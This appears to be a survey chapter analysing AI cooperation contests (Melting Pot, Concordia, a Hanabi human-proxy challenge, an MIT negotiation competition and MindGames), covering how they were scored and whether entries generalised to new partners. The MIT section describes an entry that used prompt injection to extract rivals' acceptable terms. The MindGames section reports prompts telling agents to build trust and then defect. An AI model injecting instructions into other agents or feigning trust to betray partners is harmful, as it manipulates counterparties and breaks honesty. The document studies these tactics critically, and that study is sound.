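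Later work has dealt with some of these problems. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, used a version of the method in which absent demands drop out of the formula. They merged demands that usually occurred together, since a model has little basis for separating them, and checked that the method could recover the abilities of synthetic agents. They also point out that a model fitted to one agent at a time, as it was for Melting Pot, still cannot distinguish an agent with more of an ability from tasks that give that ability more weight.

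The profiles therefore do not establish exploitation, but they make it unlikely that the winner won through reciprocity, because its 0.416 is far below Team 4's 0.820 and the winning rules also suggest it did not. The direct evidence that leading entries took advantage of strangers comes from the rules, the videos and the background returns. The case is weaker for learned entries, which have no readable rules, though the background returns could help there too. In scenarios with none of the seven demands, a merely competent entry should usually leave cooperative background agents about as well off as a baseline would, while an exploitative one should leave them worse off.

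### No re-run with new partners

Nobody appears to have published a later evaluation of the 2023 entries on new scenarios or with new partners. The 2025 analysis used the contest's own scores. Axelrod's second tournament was not fully re-run for decades, but the Melting Pot contest should be easier to re-run because the winning team put its code online and the organisers said they would release the hidden scenarios.

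The most revealing re-run would put the leading entries in the same games, since none of them ever played with another team's agents. Some might cooperate by accident. In Allelopathic Harvest, the winner, monkey_king, Tess-v1 and MeltingTeam had all settled on red berries, so they would probably agree on a crop. If the second-placed team's colour signal worked as intended, its agents would turn blue to show that they were friends, and monkey_king's agents would zap them, because their rules were to zap any green or blue player within range.

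If the winner's agents played Clean Up with monkey_king's, they would line up at the west wall while monkey_king's waited by the river. Each group would then assign its own cleaners without counting the other's, and the part-time cleaners would have to adjust if there were too many. In Territory, the winner's opening routine is so similar to the second-placed team's that their agents might briefly take each other for teammates, probably until the first missed greeting.

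## The 2024 Concordia contest for language-model agents

In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind followed the Melting Pot contest with the Concordia contest. Agents played its games in English, rather than in worlds they saw as images. Each entry was a program wrapped around a language model, and it read and wrote text to join strikes, form alliances and negotiate the price of fruit. When the top five entries played one another, the entry that had been leading came last on the organisers' main rating.

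### Games run by a language model

In Melting Pot, a simulator calculates what happens when a player fires a beam or eats an apple. The 2024 contest ran on Concordia, an open-source library in which a language model does much of this work as the game master, a role borrowed from tabletop role-playing games. A player writes a sentence about what it is trying to do, and the game master determines what happens and what each player can observe. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) explains that a game master combines ordinary code with calls to a language model. Designers can therefore fix the important rules in code and leave the rest to the model.

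Agents have a similar structure. Some parts of an agent collect context, for instance by asking the model "What kind of person am I?" and passing on the answer. One part then combines everything and chooses a single action. Entrants wrote only this surrounding code, known as scaffolding. The organisers supplied the model, Gemma 2 9B, a small one from Google, and limited how often an agent could call it at each step. Smith and colleagues write an agent's behaviour as

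LLM(f(o)),

where o is what the agent has observed and f is the entrant's code. Since every team had the same model, none could win by paying for a better one.

The rules also closed two loopholes from earlier contests. Nobody could join more than one team, which ruled out large groups of helpers like Southampton's. Each team submitted one agent for all the games, whereas the Melting Pot winner had written separate rules for each. The builders did not know in advance the memories, personality or social position of the character their agent would play in each game. A team could still write code that recognised a game from its text, but only within a single program.

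### The five games

| Game | What the players do | Where their interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | A player can gain by breaking a promise |
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub to visit with friends, though some pubs close unexpectedly | Friends prefer different pubs |
| Haggling | Negotiate fruit prices in groups of two to four merchants | A better price for the seller is a worse one for the buyer |
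| Labor Collective Action | Decide each day whether to strike or work | Workers who don't strike still benefit from a raise |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders | Each village has its own demands, and defence is costly |

A day in the strike game might begin with the game master telling the workers that the boss has cut wages and that a labour organiser wants them to walk out. The workers discuss it, and each agent's code determines what to store from the conversation and what to ask Gemma about it. Each worker then decides whether to strike. The game master reports how many struck and how the boss responded, and the next day the workers can take into account who kept their word.

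An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard. Suppose there are five workers, a day's work pays 1, and the game lasts three days. If at least four of them strike on the first day, the boss pays 3 a day for the remaining two days. In a successful strike, each striker earns 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, while a worker who stayed at work earns 7. If the strike fails and everyone then goes back to work, the strikers finish with 2 and the others with 3.

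Staying at work is therefore better by 1 point unless exactly three of the other four workers strike. In that case the fifth worker's choice decides the outcome, and striking earns 6 instead of 3. If P is the probability of this, the expected gain from striking is

3P − (1 − P) = 4P − 1,

which is positive when P is above a quarter. Conversation matters because it changes P, but more enthusiasm doesn't always help. A selfish worker who is certain that all four colleagues will strike has every reason to stay at work. A good agent has to keep count of the likely strikers, persuade the doubtful ones and remember its own promises.

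### What entrants could not see

For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and receive a score on public scenarios, with cooperative partners built by the organisers. The final evaluation began with 14 hidden scenarios, which used the same five games but changed the time, place, number of players and partners. Some of the partners were now uncooperative. As in Melting Pot, an entry's agents were sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.

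Moving a strike to another century can change how a language model plays even though the payoffs stay the same, because the model also responds to the wording. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested models in a simple coordination game in which a player can choose to reveal information. GPT models chose to reveal it more often when the researchers only relabelled the actions as red light and blue light. An agent whose code contained phrases tuned to one setting could therefore do worse in another, even with identical partners.

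Changing the number of players may matter more. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of a language model choose actions without communicating, and compared the results with a Nash equilibrium. The copies often did better than the equilibrium in most types of two-player game, but most models did worse than it in team games with three possible actions. Concordia's agents could talk, which should have made coordination easier, but they still had more to keep track of in a larger group.

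The organisers did not hold out an entire game, though they easily could have. Each entry was a general-purpose agent that read about its situation in English, so the same agents could have played a sixth game without any new code. The Melting Pot contest's format did not allow this.

### What the score measured

Smith and colleagues describe the score in two ways. In their formal protocol, it depends on the proportion of players who act cooperatively. In their account of the contest, as in the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, the organisers ranked each agent by its own returns. The two methods would give similar rankings if an agent could do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain, and the organisers tried to design the games that way.

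They did not fully succeed, and had not fully intended to. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden scenarios contained many opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour, and that some had partners with whom cooperation was impossible. In Melting Pot, the background agents' low returns had shown that leading entries were exploiting strangers. Smith and colleagues publish no such returns for Concordia, so an agent like the hypothetical H could have ranked well without anybody noticing that it exploited others.

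The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 is the highest. The score doesn't measure how often agents cooperated. Two players who always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, for example, score only 0.6 each if the highest possible score is the 5 points that a lone defector earns. Scores also varied widely between scenarios, with agents averaging close to 0.9 in one and below 0.5 in most.

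Smith and colleagues give a standard error of 0.005 for the average, which can't include the uncertainty from having only 14 scenarios. If average scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 between scenarios, that uncertainty alone would produce a standard error of about 0.05.

### Few agents clearly beat the baseline

Twenty-five teams entered the final evaluation. For comparison, the organisers also ran ready-made agents, the best of which was called the rational agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's results page, *Concordia Contest*, reports that 15 entries did better than this baseline. In a statistical analysis, Smith and colleagues found that only five were clearly better. The leads of the other ten could have been due to chance, and some of the lower entries were clearly worse than the baseline. Most teams therefore spent two months working on scaffolding for little or no improvement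 over the code the organisers provided for free.

The main ranking used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Whenever two agents are compared, the one with the better result takes rating points from the other, and it takes more if it had the lower rating. On the usual scale, an agent rated R₁ should do better than one rated R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

Elo ratings depend only on which agent did better, so they don't require averaging scores from games with different payoffs. An agent can't win the contest through one very high score, as an entry could under Melting Pot's rules.

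MegaMind led after the 14 scenarios with 1588 points. The fifth-placed agent reached the final with 1562 points and the sixth missed it with 1558, a 4-point gap that corresponds to a 50.6% chance of the fifth doing better than the sixth. The rational agent was 16th with 1477 points, and MegaMind would be expected to beat it about 65% of the time.

### Five ways to rank the same results

Like the Bradley–Terry model, Elo describes each agent by a single number and can't represent cycles of wins. The organisers therefore recalculated the ranking with methods from voting theory, which treat each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats in a majority of the scenarios. Ranked pairs accepts majorities in order, from most to least decisive, and skips any that contradict those already accepted. Iterative maximal lotteries finds a random mixture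 of agents that no single rival beats on average, places those agents at the top, and repeats the process with the rest. Another, experimental method treated every run of a scenario as a separate election.

This table shows where each method placed the five finalists after the 14 hidden scenarios. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Finalist | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Separate runs |
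|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= |
| Cha's agent | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= |

Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents ranked highest under all the ranking methods, which is true of the final but not of the stage before it. In that earlier stage, only MegaMind and fluffyagent were in the top five under every method. The eventual winner, built by Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, would have missed the final under two of the five methods.

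### The leaders play one another

The contest report sometimes gives five finalists and sometimes six. The difference is the rational agent, which the organisers added for comparison and which the tables list alongside the top five entries. These agents played games together in the final, so each entry now had partners that other teams had built to win.

Cha's agent came first in the final with an Elo rating of 1561, followed by fluffyagent with 1538 and the loss-aversion agent with 1533. The voting methods gave the same top three in the same order. The ratings in the final average exactly 1500, which suggests that the organisers calculated them afresh, so they aren't directly comparable with ratings from the earlier stage. It is fairer to compare each agent's lead over the rational agent, which took part in both stages.

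| Finalist | Lead over the rational agent in the 14 scenarios | Lead in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Cha's agent | 87 | 102 |
| fluffyagent | 100 | 79 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 85 | 74 |
| super_agent | 89 | 17 |
| MegaMind | 111 | −26 |

Three of the five agents kept most of their lead when their partners changed, and the other two lost nearly all of it. This is the contest's best evidence on whether agents generalise to new partners, and it is mixed. The five were almost level before the final, so luck could easily have changed their order, but it is a less convincing explanation for a drop of 137 points.

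How far MegaMind fell depends partly on the ranking method. Under Copeland's method, it beat all 25 rivals in the first stage but only super_agent and the rational agent in the final, where it ranked fourth of six. It could rank last by Elo and still win most of its comparisons with those two if it lost very heavily to the top three, because Elo counts every loss, while Copeland's method counts only who won the majority of comparisons between each pair.

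The agents' designs may explain the difference. Cha's agent weighed the reward it expected from an action against the common ground between the players, as his laboratory explains in *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*. Fluffyagent built a description of the situation and the other players, then consulted Gemma as a "trusted advisor" on game theory. The loss-aversion agent rated each action's possible loss from 0 to 10 and picked the one with the smallest expected loss. All three could apply their method to any partner. MegaMind, by contrast, chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, and super_agent adapted a cautious strategy to each scenario. Both designs gave their builders more to fit to the development scenarios. This explanation is tentative, because it rests on only five agents and Smith and colleagues give no margins of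 error for the final.

Recognising copies of oneself had worked well in 2004 and 2023, but it did not help here. Sherlock, an entry that looked for agents it could collude with and changed its strategy if it found any, ranked 23rd by Elo. Secret AIgent, which tried to detect its own clones so that they could cooperate, ranked 20th. Both finished below the rational agent. Gemma may have carried out the idea badly, so these results don't show that it had stopped being useful.

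### Which abilities the agents lacked

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each game with the abilities they thought it required. Smith and colleagues estimated that each of five labels lowered the average agent's expected score by between 10 and 20 percentage points: persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour. These are large effects, since the average score is about 43% of the maximum. They conclude that agents struggled where scenarios required cooperation, which is what we would expect if the contest tests what its designers intended.

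The labels are too closely tied to the games to support much more than that. There are eight labels but only five games. Coordination, hidden information and social networks apply only to the pub game. If agents did badly there, we can't tell from the data whether they failed to coordinate, to cope with missing information or to use their friendships. Persuasion applies to every game except Haggling, so its effect may largely reflect how Haggling differs from the rest. If each scenario inherited its game's labels, the estimates for individual labels must depend heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions.

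The same problem affects the agents' ability profiles, for which the organisers reused the method from their analysis of Melting Pot. In the profiles, persuasion is the main ability separating the top agents from the rational agent. But the top agents may have been better at long conversations with several characters, whether or not they persuaded anyone. The new profiles include the game and the entry's role, which the 2025 Melting Pot analysis partly left out. For some agents, though, they still predicted scores less accurately than the agent's own average did.

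### Did scores fall because teams had overfitted?

Smith and colleagues suggest that overfitting may have caused the much lower final scores that several participants reported. Teams had the opportunity to overfit, since 16 of the 20 that answered a survey after the contest said they had used submissions to the contest website to debug their agents or analyse performance. Many also watched the leaderboard and tried to work out the leaders' methods from their agents' names, and a few teams disguised their agents' names to prevent this.

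But Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants' scores fell or by how much, and they do not publish any agent's development score alongside its final score. Without this information, at least three other explanations remain possible.

One is the harder mix of partners, which could have lowered every agent's score, however little its team had tuned it.

The organisers also changed the evaluation model during the contest, and participants complained that this disrupted their performance baselines. An agent's high score in October and low score in November may therefore come from tests that used different models.

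Selective memory could also have contributed. The leaderboard was volatile, and a team is likely to compare its final result with the best score it had seen. The contest received 878 submission attempts, an average of at most 35 for each of the 25 teams that finished. If 35 submissions were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the highest score should be about 2.1 standard deviations too high, so the final score would probably be lower even if the test had not changed.

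The narrow lead over the rational agent is some evidence of overfitting. If teams had mostly learned the quirks of the development scenarios, their agents should have lost much of their advantage over a baseline that nobody had tuned on the leaderboard. Only five were clearly ahead of it in the end. However, the lead would also be narrow if Gemma was too limited for scaffolding to help much, and the rational agent has no published development scores, so we can't tell whether the lead was ever larger.

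Anyone with enough computing power could investigate this, because the organisers released the agents' code, the scenarios and the exact version of Concordia. Running the entries and the rational agent on both sets of scenarios, with one fixed version of Gemma, would show whether the entries' scores fell more than the rational agent's. Replacing only the uncooperative partners would show how much of the drop they caused. Nobody appears to have published either comparison.

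### A model that lost track of the task

Many failures had little to do with strategy. Smith and colleagues found that agents became distracted from the task, made selfish choices or forgot their goals, and that Gemma sometimes produced no meaningful output. Participants reported that agents would say one thing and then do another. This makes results in a mixed-motive game very hard to interpret, because an agent that promises to strike and then goes to work may be exploiting its colleagues or may have forgotten the promise.

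In one published excerpt from the haggling game, a merchant tells a customer that she paid two coins each for some bruised apples, then offers them for one and a half, and then for one and a quarter. Unless she was lying about the cost, she was offering to sell at a loss. The organisers used a language model to summarise and rate such conversations, and its summary included praise for her flexibility and "pragmatic agreement". Smith and colleagues report that higher ratings for traits such as fairness and empathy went with higher returns, but that finding is weaker when the ratings come from a model that can count a bad deal as skilful cooperation.

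The game master was probably another source of error. Smith and colleagues say that repeating the contest requires only Gemma 2 9B, so the same small model apparently also decided what happened in the games. They also say that a model-based component assigned the scores. A misunderstanding could therefore affect the agent's actions, the game master's account of them, or the scores.

The survey is also weak evidence that the ranking partly reflected engineering skill. Teams that rated their programming ability highly tended to finish higher, with a correlation of −0.81 between ability and rank (a low number is a good rank). For knowledge of game theory, the correlation was 0.20, so teams that claimed more knowledge tended to finish slightly lower. These are self-assessments from no more than 20 teams, so the exact figures mean little. But keeping a weak model on task could plausibly have mattered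 more than understanding the strike game.

### What newer models would change

Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024, and the best models of 2026 are far more capable, so the average of 0.426 is out of date. Because the teams designed only the scaffolding, it would be useful to know whether their entries would rank in the same order with a different model. Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that Concordia's modular structure lets researchers replace one component of an agent to find out why it fails. Replacing the model would be at least as informative, but there seems to be no published re-run of the contest's agents or scenarios with a newer one.

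Later experiments on other games suggest that the choice of model could greatly affect how much an agent cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much of a game's history models could recall in the prisoner's dilemma. When the models answered without reasoning first, Gemma 3 12B, a somewhat larger successor to the contest's model, cooperated at least 99.9% of the time at every history length, while GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with a history length of 1 but only 25% with a length of 80. An agent whose scaffolding stores long memories could therefore mostly cooperate if it ran on Gemma 3 12B and mostly defect if it ran on GPT-OSS-20B.

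More capable models don't reliably cooperate more. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested ten copies of a model on a task in which they lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini achieved 50%. Across eight models, general capability barely correlated with performance (0.16), though eight is too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Since the agents lost nothing by helping, a temptation to defect, which Concordia's agents did face, can't explain the failures.

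In actual dilemmas, *CoopEval* (2026) finds that modern models tend to defect when nothing about the game discourages it, and cooperate more when suitable mechanisms are added. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games, pairing 16 of them with one another and testing others against fixed rules such as tit for tat. The models had become similar in competitive play, but how much they cooperated still varied by developer and generation. The Concordia contest removed this variation by using one model, which made it fairer but means its results apply more narrowly.

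*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) suggests that reasoning models understand games better than older models do. It tested both on a harmony game, which resembles a social dilemma but in which cooperating is also the selfish choice. Reasoning models almost always cooperated, while older models were more easily misled by the resemblance. If reasoning models played the strike game, a broken promise would be more likely to reflect a decision than a lapse of memory, so a re-run could reveal more about cooperation than the original did.

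A re-run with several models would also pair agents with unfamiliar partners built on different models, which the 2024 contest did not do. The finalists came from different teams, but all of them used Gemma 2 9B to interpret what their partners said. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found that copies of one model can often coordinate without communicating, so the finalists may have understood one another better than agents built on different models would.

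## Contests with human-like partners and rival language models, 2025 to 2026

In the contests described so far, agents played with programs that the organisers or other entrants had designed. A 2025 challenge instead paired Hanabi agents with models trained on games between people. Agents trained only in self-play did badly with these human-like partners. Two other contests that year had hundreds of language-model agents play one another. Whether exploiting a partner raised an agent's score there depended heavily on the scoring rule.

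### Building stand-ins for human players

Testing agents with people is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore built four stand-ins for human players of the card game Hanabi, two for the two-player game and two for the three-player game.

The researchers first trained neural networks to predict people's moves in 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Networks trained only to imitate people are fragile players, because one odd move can lead to a position that never came up in the human games. When these networks played three-player games among themselves, they lost all their lives, and so scored zero, about 71% of the time.

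The researchers then let the imitators improve through self-play, but penalised them for drifting away from human habits. Training minimised

(1 − λ) × (self-play loss) + λ × (distance from the original imitator),

where the distance measures how differently the two networks rate the possible moves. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary self-play, which tends to produce private conventions, and setting it to 1 would leave the imitator as it was. The researchers used values from 0.1 to 0.3. Zero scores fell to less than 0.4% of games, and the average self-play score rose to 22.8 out of 25 with two players and 21.0 with three. People had averaged 23.1 and 22.9.

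### How human the stand-ins are

Self-play could have made the stand-ins stronger but less human, so Dizdarević and colleagues checked them against human games held out of the training data. The two-player stand-ins predicted the human's actual move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the pure imitators. They gave hints on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people. The researchers also trained a version without the penalty (λ = 0). In three-player games with two stand-ins, it averaged 6.93 points, while a pure imitator averaged 18.92. The penalty evidently helped the stand-ins keep some of what the imitators had learned from people.

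The researchers leave the obvious check, games between the stand-ins and people, to future work. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two Hanabi agents with people, using random usernames and artificial pauses to hide which players were programs. With a wide range of strangers, both agents scored higher than human experts who had played for more than 500 hours, though experts did better with other experts. One agent had trained with an imitator of human play as its partner, so this kind of practice can carry over to real people. But the groups were small, and the agents were different from the 2025 stand-ins.

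The stand-ins also represent only one community, the hanab.live players in the data, who share a large collection of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the data contain a variety of styles because players combine these conventions in many ways. But the two stand-ins for each version of the game score about as well with each other as with their own copies, which suggests that they follow nearly the same conventions. A thousand games with them therefore estimate precisely how well an agent plays with roughly one kind of partner, but not how well it would play with other kinds, such as a family that had learned Hanabi at home.

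### One run of 1,000 games

The organisers keep the human-like partners on their own server so that nobody can train against them. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. For training, it can download 3,079 human games, about 2% of the total.

These limits are much stricter than the Melting Pot contest's, which let a team collect about 20 scores on hidden scenarios. Here a team gets no score until the run is over. The limits would protect less if one team could register many variants of an agent. Even with these limits, the public leaderboard shows everyone which methods suit these partners.

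The organisers also withhold most of the human games, because an entrant with all of them could practise with something very close to the test partners. In one comparison, they trained an agent with an imitator as its partner, a method called best response to behavioural cloning. When the imitator was based on the public games, the agent scored 19.41 with the two-player stand-ins and 11.89 with the three-player ones, compared with 22.59 and 18.80 when the imitator was based on the full data.

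The first leaderboard consists of the organisers' own baselines, so it compares methods rather than rival teams. These are most of the average scores:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (no human games; avoids arbitrary conventions) | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play (trains with many self-play agents) | 14.01 | 11.55 |
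| Other-play (self-play that blocks some arbitrary conventions) | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then self-play with a penalty | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play only | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.31 |

The best self-play methods score over 24 with their own copies, but the self-play agent here averaged 10.16 with the two-player stand-ins. With three players, it scored zero in at least half of its games. Other-play's median score in the two-player game was 19, well above its average. If it averaged 19 or 20 points in the games it survived, it lost all its lives in about three games out of ten. That would mean it usually coordinated well but sometimes failed completely.

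Off-belief learning provides the best evidence of generalisation in the table. It came first in the two-player game without training on any human games, so it cannot have learned this community's habits. The researchers had no three-player version of it to test.

The imitation-only agent predicted human moves better than any other baseline trained on the public data, but scored lowest with the stand-ins. The agent built as a best response to an imitator predicted human moves very badly, but came second in the two-player game. Predicting people and playing well with them are evidently different skills, so there is reason not to rely too heavily on the prediction test when judging how human the stand-ins are.

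DeepSeek-R1's 0.59-point lead in the three-player game means little, because it played only 100 games and its average probably has a standard error of nearly a point. Its scores are also out of date, since the model is from January 2025.

Of the four tests of generalisation, the challenge covers only new partners. Dizdarević and colleagues suggest adding variants of Hanabi, such as the one with rainbow cards, which would test agents under changed rules.

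### The MIT negotiation competition

Researchers at MIT modeled a competition between language-model negotiators on Axelrod's tournaments. Entrants wrote only prompts telling a language model how to negotiate. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that 278 people entered and that 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations over all the rounds. According to MIT Sloan, the entrants came from more than 40 countries, and the results appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences.

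In the preliminary round, entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, and the organisers then tested their agents on the sale of a used table. Before the final, entrants had five days to practise on the lamp and a rental contract. In the final, every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The chair was a new scenario of a familiar kind, and the other teams' agents were new partners. The employment contract came closest to a new game, though it combined several issues, as the rental contract did.

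Contracts with several issues leave room for mutual gain. Suppose the rent is worth up to 10 points to the landlord and 4 to the tenant, while the moving date is worth up to 4 to the landlord and 10 to the tenant. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 7. If each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, both get 10. If the landlord wins on both issues, the landlord gets 14 and the tenant gets nothing, which is the same total as the even split.

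The organisers measured the value an agent claimed for itself, the value the two agents created together, the other side's satisfaction afterwards, and the number of turns. The rankings balanced value claimed against the other side's satisfaction, so an entry could lose places for treating its partners badly. The Melting Pot leaderboard had no such penalty. But a language model supplied the satisfaction ratings, and in a check their correlation with human ratings was 0.58, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Polite language, as well as fair terms, may raise such ratings.

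### Warmth, dominance and deals

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being assertive and firm). Across all negotiations, agents with warmer prompts created more value, claimed more for themselves and left the other side more satisfied. Agents with more dominant prompts claimed more value in the sales negotiations.

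Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the contract negotiations, and they no longer created more value. Dominant agents got better terms. Warm agents did well overall because they reached agreement more often. To take invented numbers, an agent that reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations, at 50 points each, averages 45 points, while one that reaches a deal in 70%, at 60 points each, averages 42.

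These are associations, and people who write good prompts may also tend to write warm ones. Vaccaro and colleagues say the results strongly support Axelrod's finding that nice programs do well, but the parallel is loose. Axelrod's nice programs never defected first, and they could retaliate because they met the same partner for many rounds. The negotiating agents met for one deal at a time, so they could not punish a partner later. The warm ones also often accepted worse terms.

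Inject+Voss, named after the negotiation writer Chris Voss, was one of the best entries at claiming value, and it relied on manipulation. It used prompt injection, which means slipping in text that the other language model treats as an instruction, to make rivals reveal the terms they would accept. It then pressed them for those terms.

The trick depended on a weakness in the rival models, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that it would not work on people. Like the invented agent H, the entry needed a particular kind of partner. It would have been near the top of a leaderboard that counted only an agent's own gains from bargaining, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction, which badly hurt its overall ranking.

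The entry that earned the most points in the contract negotiations is more likely to have general skill. Its prompt told the agent to reason privately, before negotiating, about its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities. The agent ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and second for the other side's satisfaction. Preparing this way should help with almost any partner, although the competition tested it against only one set of rivals. The prompt also included safeguards to stop rivals from extracting the private reasoning.

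### MindGames

MindGames ran from July to November 2025 as a competition of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, count 944 agents from 76 teams. The agents played four games in text:

- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields
- Codenames, in which one member of a team gives one-word clues and the other guesses words from them
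- Secret Mafia, in which villagers try to identify hidden killers
- a prisoner's dilemma with three players

The organisers advertised the last game as a test of "mixed-motive cooperation dynamics" in their *Neurips 2025 Competition (Call for Participation)*, but they did not score cooperation. In each of five rounds, the players talk and then choose separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two, with the standard payoffs. At the end, the player with the highest total, or each player tied for it, gets +1 and the others get −1.

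Each player collects 30 points if all three cooperate throughout and 10 if all three defect throughout, but both games end in a three-way tie. A player who cooperates for four rounds and defects on both others in the fifth wins alone, with 34 points to 27 for each of the others.

A player can still gain by cooperating with only one other. Two players who cooperate with each other and defect on the third each earn 4 points a round even if the third defects on them, in which case the third earns 2. The scoring rule therefore favours alliances against an outsider, much as Melting Pot's resident scenarios did.

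The RLGaming team entered agents running on GPT-5, with prompts that included instructions to build trust early and defect later. Two of these agents won 69% and 86% of their prisoner's dilemma games. The team's small trained agent won only 1.9% of 257 games against other small models. RLGaming said that its trained agents tended towards constant defection, which would lose to two rivals who cooperated with each other. That explanation is plausible, but the organisers did not publish the agents' cooperation rates.

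The software also replaced any invalid answer with cooperation. This made a rival that garbled its output easy to exploit, and a count of cooperative moves would include those failures.

### Whether MindGames ranks held

The contest had an open ladder over the summer and a final evaluation in the autumn, and the organisers reset the ratings in between. *MINDGAMES* gives full rankings only for the final, so it does not show whether the early leaders kept their places. The organisers released records of 29,571 games from both stages, which anyone could use to compare the rankings.

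Comparing results from the two stages would need some care, because the opponents changed. During the first stage, teams could inflate their ratings by repeatedly beating weak agents that the organisers kept online. In the final, the organisers mainly matched entries with one another and held the ratings of their own remaining agents constant. An agent whose rank dropped in the final may therefore have owed its earlier rank to weak opponents.

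The final provides better evidence about new partners. The team In2AI first trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a single larger model, which it prompted to be aggressive in some games and cooperative, analytical or unpredictable in others. It later added GPT-5 and other leading models as opponents. The same trained model came first overall in the three-game track in both divisions, one for small models and one with no size limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, it won 98% of its games in the small division, and one version won 94% of 32 games in the unlimited division. Its wins therefore did not depend on its rivals being small models.

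In2AI did less well in Codenames, where it had a teammate. It won 57% of its games in the small division and ranked third of the five entries listed, though the top three were close. In 34 of its 69 games, play ended because another player gave an illegal clue, so the result also reflects how reliable the other agents were.

This problem was worse in Secret Mafia. The leading small agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while other players made errors in 129. The organisers concluded that agents ranked high in this game mostly by surviving other agents' failures. That advantage should shrink as rivals become more reliable.

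Entrants in the three-game competition knew all the games in advance, although the organisers called it the Generalization Track. It tested whether agents could handle several known games and unfamiliar rivals, and the final introduced no new games or rules.

### Fixed partners and rival entries

A fixed set of partners gives every entry the same test. In a field of rivals, each entry also changes the test for the others. An invented negotiation shows how this can alter the ranking. Two agents have 10 points to divide. Two accommodating agents always take 5 each, and a dominant agent takes 7 from an accommodating one. Two dominant agents reach a deal only 40% of the time and then split evenly, so each averages 2. If d is the share of dominant agents in the field, an accommodating agent averages

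5(1 − d) + 3d = 5 − 2d,

and a dominant one averages

7(1 − d) + 2d = 7 − 5d.

| Share of dominant agents | Accommodating agent earns | Dominant agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 3.0 |

With fixed partners that always accommodate, dominance wins every time, however many entrants choose it. When entrants play one another, each one that chooses dominance makes it less successful for the rest, and once more than two-thirds choose it, accommodating agents do better. Contests among rivals therefore test how well an approach does when others are also trying to win, some with the same approach. They can also expose agents that do well only with the organisers' partners. In the Concordia contest, MegaMind led before the final but came last by Elo rating when the leading entries played one another.

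The disadvantage of ranking agents against rivals is that the rank applies only to that group of rivals. A score of 21 with the human-like Hanabi partners will mean the same in a few years, but first place among the agents of 2025 may not. Fixed partners also make it easier to see how an entry treats a known type of partner, such as an unconditional cooperator.

The MindGames organisers froze several of the contest's best small agents as a reference set for later entries. In the prisoner's dilemma, a new agent plays 36 games against the three possible pairs of reference agents, which gives its win rate a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. These opponents began as rival entries, so they are less artificial than most house agents. But anyone can practise against them without limit. The Hanabi organisers prevented this by keeping their stand-ins on a server.

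The negotiation competition is easier to check. Its agents met in separate pairs and the researchers have released the transcripts, so anyone could remove a group of agents and recalculate the results, as Au did for the 2005 prisoner's dilemma tournament. Leaving out the rivals that revealed their limits would show how much of Inject+Voss's success came from them.
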